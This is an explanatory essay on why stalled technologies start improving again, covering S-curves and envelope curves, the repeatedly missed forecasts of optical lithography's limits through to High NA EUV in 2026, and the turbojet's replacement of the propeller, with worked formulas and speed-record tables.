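# How stalled technologies start improving again: mechanisms, historical cases and the difficulty of forecasting

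## Performance curves, stalls and restarts

A technology's performance seldom improves at a steady pace. It may rise for decades, level off while engineers keep working on it, and then rise again after someone introduces a new component, design or physical principle. Economists had noticed the levelling-off by 1930, when Simon Kuznets cited the German economist Wolff's argument that each further improvement costs more as a technology nears its long-run level of performance (Ayres, 1987, *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*). The renewed rise is harder to foresee, and missing it can be expensive. *Technological Forecasting* (Gonod, 1990), a paper for the United Nations' industrial development agency, gives the example of large centralised data-processing systems, which looked like a sensible investment until the microprocessor arrived.

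### One number for light

Artificial lighting is a convenient example because one performance metric, luminous efficacy, captures much of what people want from a lamp. Luminous efficacy is the light a lamp gives off, in lumens, divided by the power it draws, in watts. Lumens measure only light that the human eye can see, so an infrared laser has an efficacy of zero. Engineers and governments use this metric in practice. For example, according to the National Academies, a US lighting research programme aimed to get more lumens out of each watt.

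The frontier is the best value of the metric that anyone has reached by a given date, and the performance curve is the frontier plotted against time or effort. William Nordhaus calculated in 1996 that an open fire gives 0.00235 lumens per watt, according to HumanProgress' *lighting costs near nothing now*. An ordinary incandescent bulb gives about 12. The newest light sources reach 200, according to *From Delancey Place* (2023), about 85,000 times the figure for the fire.

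Physics rules out another rise on that scale. Resilience's *Spectral Extravaganza* explains that one watt of pure green light at a wavelength of 555 nanometres, where the eye is most sensitive, carries 683 lumens. No lamp can produce more lumens per watt, and a white lamp must produce fewer because white light includes colours that the eye registers less strongly.

A famous invention doesn't always improve on the best existing performance. *Elektron*, a history of electrical systems by Ausubel and Marchetti, estimates that arc lights, which preceded Edison's lamp, were about 10 percent efficient, compared with less than 0.1 percent for a candle. Edison's incandescent lamp of 1879 was slightly worse than arc lights in both efficiency and quality of light, but it was far more practical, which lumens per watt doesn't measure.

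A stall is a period in which the frontier rises much more slowly than before, or not at all. A restart is the end of a stall, when a technical change makes the frontier rise quickly again. Whether a stall appears in the record depends on the metric. Ayres gives the example of furnaces. Smelting iron ore takes about 1,100°C, but making steel in bulk takes more than 1,540°C. Going from 1,300 to 1,350°C therefore made little difference, while going from 1,500 to 1,550°C made large-scale steelmaking possible. These steps look equal on a chart of furnace temperature, but a chart of how much steel a furnace can make would show no change for the first and a large increase for the second.

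### The S-curve

Many writers describe a single technology's progress as an S-curve, a path that rises slowly, then fast, then slowly towards a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic function:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

P(t) is performance at time t, K is the ceiling, r sets how fast the curve climbs, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The date t0 is the inflection point, where improvement stops speeding up and starts to slow down. Performance at t0 is half of K.

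Suppose a type of lamp has a ceiling of 100 lumens per watt and r is 0.2 per year. It gives 1.8 lumens per watt twenty years before the inflection point, 11.9 ten years before it, 50 at the inflection point, 88.1 ten years later and 98.2 ten years after that. The two middle decades each add about 38 lumens per watt, and the two outer ones about 10. Percentage growth, however, falls from the start. It is close to 20 percent a year when the lamp is new, 10 percent at the inflection point and 2 percent when the lamp reaches 90 lumens per watt. Two people with the same data can therefore disagree about when the slowdown began if one looks at percentages and the other at lumens per watt.

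Ayres explains the S-shape by feedback. Early workers in a field build up shared knowledge and measuring techniques, which make later workers more productive. Eventually the best ideas have been used, and each improvement is harder to find. The formula comes from the study of growth, and Modis (2007) insists that using it requires something that can multiply and a niche of finite capacity. He was responding to Cesare Marchetti's provocative claim that "Anything that begins and ends an existence will fit a logistic." Performance meets those conditions only by analogy. Many technologies follow no S-curve, and even when one does, estimates of K are unreliable before the curve has flattened. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard methods.

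The management consultant Richard Foster gave the idea its best-known form in a 1986 book, where he plotted performance against research effort instead of time. In his account, as summarised in *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020), early effort yields little measured improvement because it goes into learning, experiments and failures. Once engineers know what works, the same effort yields much more. Returns then shrink as the technology approaches its physical limits or the limits of its basic architecture.

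Foster's figures for rayon tyre cord, which Ayres reproduces, show the later part of this path. The first $60 million of research raised performance by 800 percent, the next $15 million by 25 percent, and the last $25 million by 5 percent. Returns fell later than these percentages suggest. If each percentage applies to the level already reached, a performance index that starts at 1 rises to 9, then to 11.25, then to about 11.8. Each million dollars added about 0.13 points in the first stage, 0.15 in the second and 0.02 in the third, so performance levelled off only during the final $25 million of spending. By then nylon cord was already better than rayon, and polyester was improving quickly.

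Rising budgets can hide falling returns when performance is plotted only against time. The first process for cracking heavy oil into petrol, introduced in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop and doubled the petrol yield of a barrel of crude. Its main successors, the last of them introduced in 1942, cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million to develop, and each improved performance by 22 to 35 percent. Performance therefore kept improving over three decades, but the curve flattens sharply after the first $92,000 when plotted against spending.

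A performance curve can flatten for reasons other than a physical limit. Ayres notes that in a mature industry, a new product can mean writing off specialised machinery, which discourages change even when improvement is physically possible. Progress may also depend on an advance in another trade. Seventeenth-century scientists knew that navigation needed a clock unaffected by a ship's motion, but the spring-driven chronometer required good spring steel, which was hard to make until Benjamin Huntsman developed his crucible process in the 1740s.

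A firm's strategy also affects its performance curve. Gans and colleagues compare two electric-car companies that started with the same lithium-ion batteries. Better Place built its business around existing batteries and swapped them at stations, while Tesla invested more in developing them. Better Place went into liquidation in 2013, and Tesla benefited as battery costs fell by 90 percent between 2010 and 2018. We can't tell from two companies how much of an S-curve depends on firms' choices, but their histories do show that one firm's flat curve is weak evidence about the technology.

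### Jumps, changes of slope and successions of curves

People use "breakthrough" for several different events, and the differences matter for anyone trying to measure or forecast them.

A jump, which the literature calls a discontinuity, is a single advance far above the past trend. Its size is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a technology stands at 50 units and has been gaining 2 a year, it should reach 52 next year. If a new design takes it to 82 instead, the extra 30 units amount to a jump of 15 years. The technology then continues to gain 2 units a year from the higher level.

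A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of improvement, with or without a jump. If the same technology starts improving by 6 units a year instead of 2, it goes from 50 to 56, then to 62, then to 68. No single year is remarkable, and nobody could identify the day the change happened. After one year the technology is only 4 units above the old trend, which could easily be noise. After ten years it is at 110, compared with 70 on the old trend. That difference equals 20 years of progress at the earlier rate, more than the jump in the previous example.

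The remaining case is a succession of S-curves, in which each design's performance rises and levels off, but a better design takes over. The table shows three imaginary designs with ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000 units. Their inflection points are 20 years apart, and r is 0.4 per year for all three.

| Year | Design A | Design B | Design C | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 5.0 |
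| 10 | 9.8 | 1.8 | under 0.1 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 50 | 0.3 | 50 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 98 | 18 | 98 |
| 40 | 10.0 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 100 | 982 | 982 |

An engineer who works on design A sees progress stall after year 10. The frontier pauses for only about four and a half years, until design B overtakes design A, and then rises fivefold in less than six years. Someone who checks the frontier once every 20 years sees it go from 5 to 50 to 500, which looks like steady growth of 12 percent a year without a pause.

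Forecasters call the smooth curve that touches each successive S-curve an envelope. MarketingProfs' *Envelope S-Curves* specifies that the technologies must provide the same benefits. Robert Ayres defended forecasting by envelope curves in a 1968 chapter and a 1969 book. The method appeals to forecasters because they can extend the envelope without knowing what the next design will be.

Lighting fits the description fairly well. More than a century after Edison, the ordinary incandescent bulb still gave about 12 lumens per watt. Most of the later work had gone into making bulbs cheaper and easier to get. This was a very long stall for the bulb's makers, but people who wanted electric light could switch to fluorescent tubes from the 1930s, and later to sources with many times the bulb's efficacy. Ausubel and Marchetti draw a single logistic curve for lamps, from the paraffin candle through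 Edison's first lamp to the tungsten filament, and another for engines, on which steam engines give way to steam turbines and then gas turbines over three centuries.

Ausubel and Marchetti's data on American power lines are less smooth. They use the square of the highest operating voltage as a rough measure of capacity, and find one S-curve on top of another, with midpoints in 1921 and 1975. Two to three decades of rapid expansion alternated with a period of consolidation about as long. Here progress paused in transmission capacity as a whole, as well as in individual designs. Ausubel and Marchetti suspect that the limit was at least partly social, because new lines need rights of way and few were available.

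An envelope is easy to draw once the later curves exist. But it can stall like any other curve, so extending it before then means assuming that another design will arrive in time. *Turning point* (Ayres, 2006) gives the old argument for extrapolation, which is that the economy has so much inertia that the future is more likely to continue past trends than to break with them. By then Ayres had grown doubtful. The efficiency with which industrial societies turn energy into useful work was improving much more slowly than before, and he expected further slowdown unless there was a huge scientific breakthrough or a radical change of policy.

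### Two meanings of "disruptive"

The word "disruptive" usually has the meaning that Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School gave it in the 1990s. In his theory, a disruptive product starts out worse on the measure that an established firm's customers care about, but other buyers want it for different reasons. It then improves fast on the main measure until it overtakes the older technology. The established firm, which had little reason to take the product seriously, loses its market. Gans and colleagues list several critics who question the theory's logic or the evidence for it.

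Photocopying shows how such an opening can arise. Adner and Levinthal recall in *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution* that early Xerox machines were too complex and unreliable for most offices, but firms that made master plates for offset printing could use them. Each buyer has a minimum performance below which a product is worthless at any price, and the plate-makers' minimum was lower than that of ordinary offices. Ordinary offices started buying only after the machines had improved enough to meet their higher minimum. Sales can therefore surge even when a technology improves gradually, which is one reason to keep adoption curves separate from performance curves.

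In the wider sense used here, a disruptive change is any technical change that ends a stall. It may start out worse than the existing technology on the main metric, or it may be better from the outset. Gonod says the move from optical to electron microscopes raised resolving power by a factor of 1,000 or even 10,000, and attributes the gain to a change of technological principle. This explanation does not require cheap machines, neglected customers or a complacent incumbent.

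### What ends a stall, and who could have known

Ayres was fairly confident that stalls end when someone overcomes a specific barrier, often with a material or process from another field, and that technically informed people had foreseen the great majority of major opportunities. But he thought exact timing was very difficult to predict, and he acknowledged that some discoveries were real surprises, such as X-rays, penicillin and the laser.

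Gonod was more pessimistic. He thought forecasters could say something about how existing processes would develop, since engineers recombine known principles, but that nobody could forecast the discovery of a new principle. He listed the transistor among the devices that no one had foreseen, but Ayres describes it as the result of a deliberate search. Around 1940 a few senior people in the Bell telephone system saw that electromechanical relays would consume huge amounts of power by the 1960s, and Bell Laboratories went looking for a low-power switch. A team of three did most of the work, and by 1948 they had one.

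The two accounts are compatible. Bell's managers knew what they needed and had good reason to search for it, but in 1940 they did not know that a semiconductor device would work or that it would be ready in eight years. A forecast that a stall will end can rest on a known need, means or date, and evidence of the need alone does little to establish the means or the date.

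## Limits that gave way: optical lithography

Around 1977, chipmakers needed ever finer circuits, and the machines that printed circuits with light seemed close to a physical limit. Experts expected X-rays or electron beams to take over within about a decade. But optical machines had passed the supposed limit by 1987, and twenty years later they were printing features about thirty times finer than it allowed. The experts' formula for the limit was sound, and Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced the error to the numbers they had put into it.

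### How light prints a circuit

A chip begins as part of a silicon wafer. The manufacturer coats the wafer with resist, a chemical that reacts to light, and loads it into a machine called an aligner. A mask, a template of the circuit pattern, sits between the light source and the wafer, and the aligner projects its image onto the resist. A chemical developer then washes away the exposed resist. The remaining resist forms a pattern that guides the next step, such as depositing material. In the early 1990s a manufacturer might repeat this cycle twenty times for one chip, lining up each layer precisely with the one before.

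The performance metric is minimum feature size, the smallest pattern element a machine can print, so the frontier moves down as the technology improves. Aligners of the late 1960s cost a few thousand dollars and printed features of 10 to 15 micrometres (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). By 1994 a production machine cost two to three million dollars and printed features well under one micrometre. Finer features were valuable because smaller circuits ran faster and cooler, at least until processor clock speeds stalled in the 2000s.

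Two formulas describe what an aligner can do:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / NA

depth of focus = k2 × wavelength / NA²

Resolution is the size of the smallest image the machine can focus, so a smaller number is better. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. Fine patterns spread light over wide angles, so a lens that gathers a wider cone captures finer detail. The number k1 accounts for much of what else affects resolution, including the quality of the resist and how tightly the factory controls its process.

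Depth of focus is the range of heights over which the image stays sharp. Wafers are never perfectly flat, so the manufacturer needs some margin. Halving the wavelength halves both the width of the smallest printable feature and the depth of focus. Doubling the aperture also halves the feature width, but it cuts depth of focus to a quarter. A lens that can print very fine lines can therefore be useless in a factory that can't keep the wafer in focus.

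### The forecast of about 1977

The aligners of the late 1970s used light with a wavelength of 0.436 micrometres. Experts took k1 to be about 1 and believed that the aperture could not rise much above 0.167, which gives a resolution of 0.436 / 0.167, or 2.6 micrometres. They also thought it would be difficult to use wavelengths much shorter than 0.240 micrometres, so they predicted that optical lithography would reach its limit at a resolution of 0.240 / 0.167, or 1.44 micrometres.

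The figure of 0.167 came partly from a demand by the machines' users. Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. Henderson sets k2 at 0.5, so the largest aperture that meets this demand follows from the two formulas:

k2 × wavelength / NA² = 3 × k1 × wavelength / NA

NA = k2 / (3 × k1) = 0.5 / 3 = 0.167

The wavelength cancels out, so as long as users insisted on a ratio of three to one and k1 stayed at 1, no light source would allow a larger aperture, and the best resolution was always six times the wavelength. Shorter wavelengths then looked like the only way to improve resolution. The experts expected X-rays and electrons to take over because their wavelengths are much shorter than those of visible or ultraviolet light.

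A more general formula shows that much of the limit had nothing to do with light. If D is the ratio of depth of focus to resolution that users demand, the smallest printable feature is D × k1² × wavelength / k2. D describes what chipmakers could tolerate in their factories, and k1 depends heavily on their chemicals and working methods.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The first assumption to fail was about the machine's design. From 1974 to 1980 the leading aligners used curved mirrors to scan the image across the whole wafer. Lin, in *Marching of the microlithography horses* (2007), explains that these mirrors form a good image only within a narrow ring, which limited their aperture to 0.18. The rival design, the stepper, used glass lenses and exposed one small field at a time, moving the wafer between exposures. The smaller field made a larger aperture much easier to build.

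According to Lin, with k1 at 0.8, a mirror machine using light of 0.365 micrometres could resolve 1.6 micrometres, while a stepper with an aperture of 0.28 could resolve 1.25 micrometres even with the older 0.436-micrometre light. He dates a Canon stepper with an aperture of 0.31 to 1975, so a lens that exceeded the supposed maximum may have existed before the forecast. Henderson dates the introduction of such machines to 1978 and says their wide acceptance became clear only in 1980.

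The experts had also considered glass lenses a mature technology. Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies with long experience in optics, entered the industry in the early 1980s and made advances that took Western competitors years to match. At a numerical aperture of 0.43, which Henderson uses in her charts, shortening the wavelength of light from 0.436 to 0.240 micrometres reduces the smallest resolvable feature from 1.0 to 0.56 micrometres.

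These lenses were useful mainly because chipmakers relaxed their old demand for depth of focus. At an aperture of 0.43 and a k1 of 1, depth of focus is only 1.2 times the resolution. But chipmakers worked harder at managing focus as they approached the limit, and by 1994 the most advanced accepted a depth of focus about equal to the resolution. That allows an aperture of 0.50 and a resolution of 0.48 micrometres.

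Finally, better resists, finer alignment and tighter process control reduced k1 from 1 to about 0.8 in production and 0.5 in research. The table shows the cumulative effect of the changes at a constant wavelength of 0.240 micrometres.

| Change | k1 | Aperture | Resolution (micrometres) | Depth of focus (micrometres) | Depth / resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of about 1977 | 1.0 | 0.167 | 1.44 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
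| Early stepper lens | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Better glass lens | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 1.2 |
| Users accept one to one | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| Better resists and control, production | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 1.25 |
| Better resists and control, research | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 2.0 |

Resolution improves sixfold with no change in wavelength. The lenses in the second and third rows help only if users accept less depth of focus, but a lower k1 helps even if they do not. With k1 at 0.5 and the original three-to-one requirement, the permitted aperture rises to 0.33 and the resolution improves to 0.36 micrometres, a quarter of the supposed limit.

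### Belief in a limit, and where the money went

Henderson collected research costs and sales for every aligner development project from 1962, when work on the first commercial product began, to 1986. She interviewed more than a hundred people between March 1987 and May 1988, including, where possible, the senior design engineer on each project. She then sent her written histories back to people in the industry for correction.

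Her chart of predicted limits against actual performance shows optical machines overtaking one prediction after another. By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected optical machines to lose the most advanced work within three or four years. Yet her plot of feature size against cumulative research effort looked like one of Foster's S-curves levelling off, and someone who trusted his theory would have concluded that the technology was nearly exhausted.

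Companies invested heavily on the basis of these expectations. Investment in electron-beam and X-ray lithography began before 1970, and IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. Henderson concludes that the idea of a technological life cycle is a poor guide to physical limits but may be a good guide to where an industry will invest. If companies believe an older technology is near its limit and stop funding it, they can make that belief come true. She points out that if X-ray lithography had arrived on time, historians could have neatly attributed the change to optical machines running out of usable wavelengths. Her later chapter, *On the dynamics of forecasting in technologically complex environments* (Henderson, 1997), accepts the life cycle as a description after the fact but warns that using it uncritically to forecast may be dangerous.

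Her evidence that the predicted limits failed is strong, since the predictions and the machines' performance are both on record. Her evidence for the claim about investment is weaker. She calls her work on the causes preliminary, and a large company might sensibly fund X-ray lithography as insurance without believing that optical lithography had reached its limit. Nor was the belief self-fulfilling in this case, because Nikon and Canon kept improving optical machines. A single case of failed forecasts also can't show how often such forecasts fail.

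Optical progress also made the task harder for competing technologies. The designers of the first X-ray aligners aimed for features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 they needed about 0.1 micrometres to replace optical machines. X-rays pass straight through ordinary masks, so engineers had to develop new mask materials. They also had no lens that could shrink an X-ray image, so the pattern on the mask had to be as fine as the circuit itself. Lin calculated that, with other sources of error held equal, line widths vary by about 17 percent when the mask is the same size as the circuit and 9 percent when it is four times the size.

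### Later forecasts of the end

Predictions of this kind began before 1977 and continued long after. Lin quotes a 1975 article that put the practical limit of optical techniques at about 5 micrometres. Another article in the same issue reported features of 0.5 micrometres, made with ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 0.25 micrometres. Lin suspects that the 5-micrometre limit referred to proximity printing, in which the mask sits just above the wafer and there is no lens.

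Burn Lin, who worked for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, made similar mistakes even though he knew the formulas well. He had published the k1 and k2 coefficients in 1987, as he recalled in *Reflection on the Last 17 Years* (2004). Also in 1987, he wrote that a resolution of 0.18 micrometres was "not impossible". This was bold when factories were printing 0.75, but it was still too pessimistic. He had not anticipated chemical-mechanical polishing, which flattens the wafer's surface and reduced the depth of focus that chipmakers needed from 0.65 micrometres to less than 0.2. He later moved his limit to 0.13 micrometres, but again he underestimated the achievable aperture and overestimated the depth of focus that chipmakers needed. By 2007 he put the limit at 0.019 micrometres.

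Gordon Moore of Intel was equally doubtful. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), he could not see conventional optics going beyond 0.18 micrometres, though he admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level". He thought this time would be different because almost every material absorbs the light needed for finer features. He was more worried about money. A piece of production equipment that cost about $12,000 in 1968 would soon cost $12 million, and he expected finance to control the rate of progress.

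Semiconductor Digest (2007) described a lithography conference where people predicted the end of optical lithography every year, even as chipmakers continued to rely on it.

### From excimer lasers to extreme ultraviolet

Wavelengths did become shorter. Excimer lasers, which produce deep ultraviolet light, entered production around 1989. The industry eventually settled on a wavelength of 193 nanometres (0.193 micrometres), which it used through the 2010s, according to Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*. Optics & Photonics News' *A roadmap for optical lithography* describes 157 nanometres as the preferred next step from 1997 to 2003, when problems with materials and the economics of growing crystals ended the effort. Moore was therefore right to worry about materials, but they became an obstacle at a shorter wavelength than he had feared.

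Engineers then increased the aperture again by filling the gap between lens and wafer with water. Numerical aperture equals the refractive index of the medium next to the wafer multiplied by the sine of the widest angle at which light arrives, so in air it can't exceed 1. Water has an index of about 1.44 at 193 nanometres, which allowed apertures of up to 1.35. At the 2007 conference, companies presented chips of the 45-nanometre generation made with this immersion technique.

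At this point lithographers reached a limit that better resists could not remove. A pattern of repeating lines splits light into several beams, and the lens must capture at least two of them to form an image, so k1 can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The finest lines possible with water immersion are therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres wide, with gaps of the same width.

Manufacturers got past this limit by using more than one exposure. In double patterning, they print every second line first and then print the others in between. The limit still applies to each exposure, but together the exposures make a finer circuit than one could alone. The extra steps cost money. Semiconductor Digest later wrote that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had been "on life support" since double patterning became necessary.

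Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and comes from a hot metal plasma. The machines that use it work in a vacuum and focus it with mirrors, because lenses would absorb it. Planners at the research consortium International Sematech aimed for first use in 2007. Chipmakers were using it by 2020 to make the generation of chips known as 5 nanometres.

The return to mirrors again limited the aperture. Standard EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33, compared with 1.35 for water immersion. The wavelength is 14 times shorter, but because the aperture is smaller, resolution at the same k1 improves only about 3.5 times.

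Older light sources have kept much of the market because only the finest layers of a chip need EUV. In the third quarter of 2026, the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, sold 17 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It also sold 45 immersion machines and 19 that use 365-nanometre light from a mercury lamp. Deep ultraviolet and mercury-lamp machines together brought in slightly more revenue than EUV machines.

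### High-aperture machines in 2026

3DTested's *Intel installs industry's first commercial High-NA EUV lithography tool* reports that ASML's newest EUV machines, known as High NA, have an aperture of 0.55. Raising the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 makes the smallest features 40 percent smaller, but it also reduces depth of focus by 64 percent, from 62 nanometres to 22 with k2 at 0.5. Manufacturers therefore face the same trade-off between feature size and depth of focus that worried the experts in 1977, at about a two-hundredth of the scale.

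High NA EUV machines are now in limited production use. In July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using them for certain layers of some of its Panther Lake processors. This was earlier than ASML's chief executive had forecast. TrendForce (2025) reported in December 2025 that he expected high-volume manufacturing to begin in 2027 and 2028. The announcement is good evidence that High NA works in a factory. But Intel has also qualified the same layers on standard EUV machines, with matching yields, so the announcement is not evidence that these processors needed High NA.

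Ten High NA machines were running at four customers by September 2026, and TrendForce (2026) reports that such machines had exposed more than 1.35 million wafers. Intel exposed over a million of these, a count that ASML (2026) says includes testing and research as well as production. High NA machines have a smaller exposure field with today's six-inch masks, so designers must either fit their chips into it or stitch two exposures together. ASML and TSMC (2026) plan a pilot line for twelve-inch masks by 2031 and want the masks ready for production by 2033.

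Price has delayed the adoption of High NA EUV machines more than optics has, so Moore's warning about finance has held up better than his doubts about 0.18 micrometres. A High NA machine costs about $400 million, twice as much as a standard EUV machine, and TSMC had questioned whether it was worth the money. TSMC now plans to use the machines in production from 2030, while Samsung and SK Hynix intend to start in 2028, according to The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, argues that adoption now depends less on the promise of the optics than on whether chipmakers can justify the added cost.

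### The direction and the date

The forecasters of 1977 were right that chipmakers would eventually need much shorter wavelengths. But EUV reached production about three decades after they had expected optical machines to be replaced, and it was not the replacement they had in mind. An EUV machine still projects a reduced image of a mask, as its optical predecessors did. Electron beams did become important in the industry, but mainly for making the masks.

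The forecast date was so far off because the forecasters considered shorter wavelengths the only practical way forward. By a rough calculation, shorter wavelengths contributed less than either larger apertures or lower k1 to the improvement between the late 1970s and 2007. Over that period, the features printed by optical machines shrank from 2.6 micrometres to 0.045, a factor of 58. The wavelength fell from 436 nanometres to 193, a factor of 2.3. If the 2007 machines had an aperture of 1.35, larger apertures contributed a factor of about 8 and lower k1 a factor of about 3.

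Under the assumptions of 1977, printing 45-nanometre features would have required light with a wavelength of about 7.5 nanometres, shorter than that of EUV. The forecasters were right that optical lithography would fail if lenses, resists and factory practice stayed as they were. To predict when the change would come, they would have had to predict how far each of these would improve, including polishing methods that Lin, a specialist, still did not foresee ten years later.

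## New principles and new parts: the turbojet and the hard disk

Lithographers kept projecting light through a mask and improved almost everything else in the process. Other stalls ended when engineers replaced a working principle or a part. In the 1940s aircraft designers replaced the piston engine and propeller with the turbojet, whose principle suited high speeds better. Hard-disk makers kept the same basic machine for decades and changed one part at a time.

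### Why propellers fail at high speed

A propeller blade is a small rotating wing. Its tip moves forward with the aircraft and also travels in a circle, so its speed through the air is

tip speed = √(V² + (πnD)²)

The tip of a propeller moves through the air at √(V² + (πnD)²), where V is the speed of the aircraft, n is the number of turns per second and D is the diameter of the propeller. If a three-metre propeller turns 25 times a second, its tip moves at 236 metres per second from rotation alone. When the aircraft flies at 360 km/h, the tip moves at 256 metres per second, three-quarters of the speed of sound at sea level. At 720 km/h, it moves at 309 metres per second. That is 91 percent of the speed of sound at sea level, but slightly faster than sound at 11 kilometres, where the air is colder and sound travels more slowly.

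Air speeds up as it flows around a propeller blade, so some of the flow becomes supersonic before the tip does. Shock waves then form, drag rises sharply and lift falls. The engine needs more power to turn the propeller, which produces less thrust. A designer can make the propeller turn more slowly, but there is a limit to how much. If the tip must stay below 90 percent of the speed of sound at an altitude of 11 kilometres, its rotational speed can reach 219 metres per second on an aircraft flying at 540 km/h, but only 89 metres per second on one flying at 900 km/h.

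Making piston aircraft faster also required much more powerful engines. Drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so the power needed grows roughly with the cube, and doubling an aircraft's speed takes about eight times the power. Piston aircraft engines went from under 350 horsepower in 1925 to over 3,500 in 1945, according to Meher-Homji's *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery*. That tenfold increase would slightly more than double the speed of an otherwise unchanged aircraft, and the bigger engines were also heavier.

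The two problems are separable. The Soviet Tu-95 bomber of the 1950s reached about 900 km/h with propellers driven by gas turbines, and each turbine was several times as powerful as the largest wartime piston engines.

### A failure predicted in advance

Propeller aircraft were still getting faster almost every year in the late 1920s. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant asked why anyone would abandon a technology that was doing so well. His answer was what he called a presumptive anomaly. This arises when the present design has not yet failed, but science indicates that it will fail under some future conditions or that a very different design would do much better.

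In Constant's account, aerodynamic theory implied that a well-streamlined aircraft could fly close to the speed of sound, far faster than any aircraft of the day, but that a propeller would work badly at such speeds. An engineer who believed both had a reason to look for another engine years before a pilot ran into the problem.

Frank Whittle, a cadet at the Royal Air Force's college, submitted his ideas for a turbojet to his superiors in 1928 and filed a patent on 16 January 1930, according to *Jet engine*. A turbojet compresses air, burns fuel in it and passes the hot gas through a turbine, which extracts just enough power to drive the compressor. The rest of the energy leaves as a fast jet that pushes the aircraft forward. At constant engine power, a propeller's thrust falls as the aircraft speeds up, but a turbojet's thrust changes much less.

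In Germany, Hans von Ohain started work on a jet engine in 1935. Meher-Homji says that both men clearly saw the need to replace propellers for high-speed flight. Von Ohain also had another motive, since he later recalled how much he had disliked the noise and vibration of a piston-engined airliner.

The turbojet was hard to build even once it was clear why the propeller would fail. Whittle needed a compressor that raised air pressure fourfold, while existing ones raised it 2.5 times. He also needed to raise compressor efficiency from 65 to 80 percent, which cuts the power required for the same compression by almost a fifth. The fuel had to burn ten times as intensely as in the best boilers. The British government showed little interest, and progress was slow. Whittle first ran an engine on a test bench in 1937.

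### What the experts at Langley did instead

American engineers had much of the same aerodynamic knowledge but came to a different conclusion. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of the US government's Langley aeronautical laboratory, begins its account with a 1923 paper by Edgar Buckingham of the Bureau of Standards. Buckingham calculated that a jet would burn four times as much fuel as a conventional engine with the same thrust, even at 250 miles per hour, the highest speed anyone was then considering. He saw no practical future for jets, even in war.

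Speed makes a large difference to this comparison. The share of a jet's mechanical energy that goes into moving the aircraft is approximately

2 / (1 + exhaust speed / flight speed)

If the exhaust leaves a jet engine at 600 metres per second relative to the aircraft, 31 percent of the engine's mechanical energy goes into moving the aircraft at an airspeed of 250 miles per hour, and 54 percent at 500. A propeller wastes less energy at low speed because it pushes a large amount of air gently. As the aircraft flies faster, the jet becomes more efficient and the propeller eventually loses efficiency to shock waves.

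Buckingham also assumed that an aircraft turbine would have to be as massive as the industrial turbines used with blast furnaces. His reasoning was sound but started from wrong assumptions, as in the lithography forecasts that Henderson studied.

Langley's engine specialists accepted his verdict for more than a decade. When a naval supply officer, Sidney Vaughn, proposed a gas-turbine jet in the late 1920s, two of them rejected it as too heavy and inefficient. Eastman Jacobs, an aerodynamicist, wanted some simple tests, but the head of the laboratory sided with the engine specialists, although he allowed that jets might have an advantage in very fast military aircraft. American airlines were then trying to fly reliably at 100 to 200 miles per hour and didn't need an engine designed for 500.

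By 1939 the fastest aircraft were encountering shock-wave effects, and Jacobs had a colleague redo Buckingham's calculations for 500 miles per hour. This time the results favoured jet propulsion. But Langley's engineers chose a hybrid, in which an ordinary piston engine drove a fan inside a duct and burning fuel heated the air behind the fan. They built a test rig mostly from cheap sheet iron and worked on the project until it was cancelled in March 1943. Because of military secrecy, they knew nothing definite about British turbojets until that summer, or about German ones until 1944.

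Jacobs had even helped design a part that turbojets need, the compressor. In 1938 he and Eugene Wasielewski built one in which air flows straight through rows of blades. When the blades broke during a test, he wrongly blamed a basic structural weakness and gave up on the design. Langley's reports on the compressor's efficiency seem to have later led American manufacturers to prefer this type for their jet engines.

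Langley's experience shows the limits of the presumptive anomaly as an explanation. Its engineers understood the problem at least as well as anyone, yet they backed a machine that kept the piston engine. The anomaly gave them a reason to look for a replacement, but they still had to guess which one would work.

### The speed records

The first turbojet aircraft, Germany's Heinkel 178, flew on 27 August 1939. Its engine produced about 1,100 pounds of thrust, just enough for a small aircraft. Britain's first jet followed in May 1941, and the American Bell XP-59A flew in October 1942. The production version of the Bell aircraft was still slower than the best American propeller fighters.

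The table shows selected official world speed records, with the average yearly gain since the record in the row above.

| Date | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) | Gain per year (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Piston | 429 | |
| October 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Piston | 709 | 26 |
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 755 | 10 |
| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 | 34 |
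| September 1948 | North American F-86A | Jet | 1,080 | 36 |
| March 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,822 | 99 |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 3,332 | 165 |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 | 18 |

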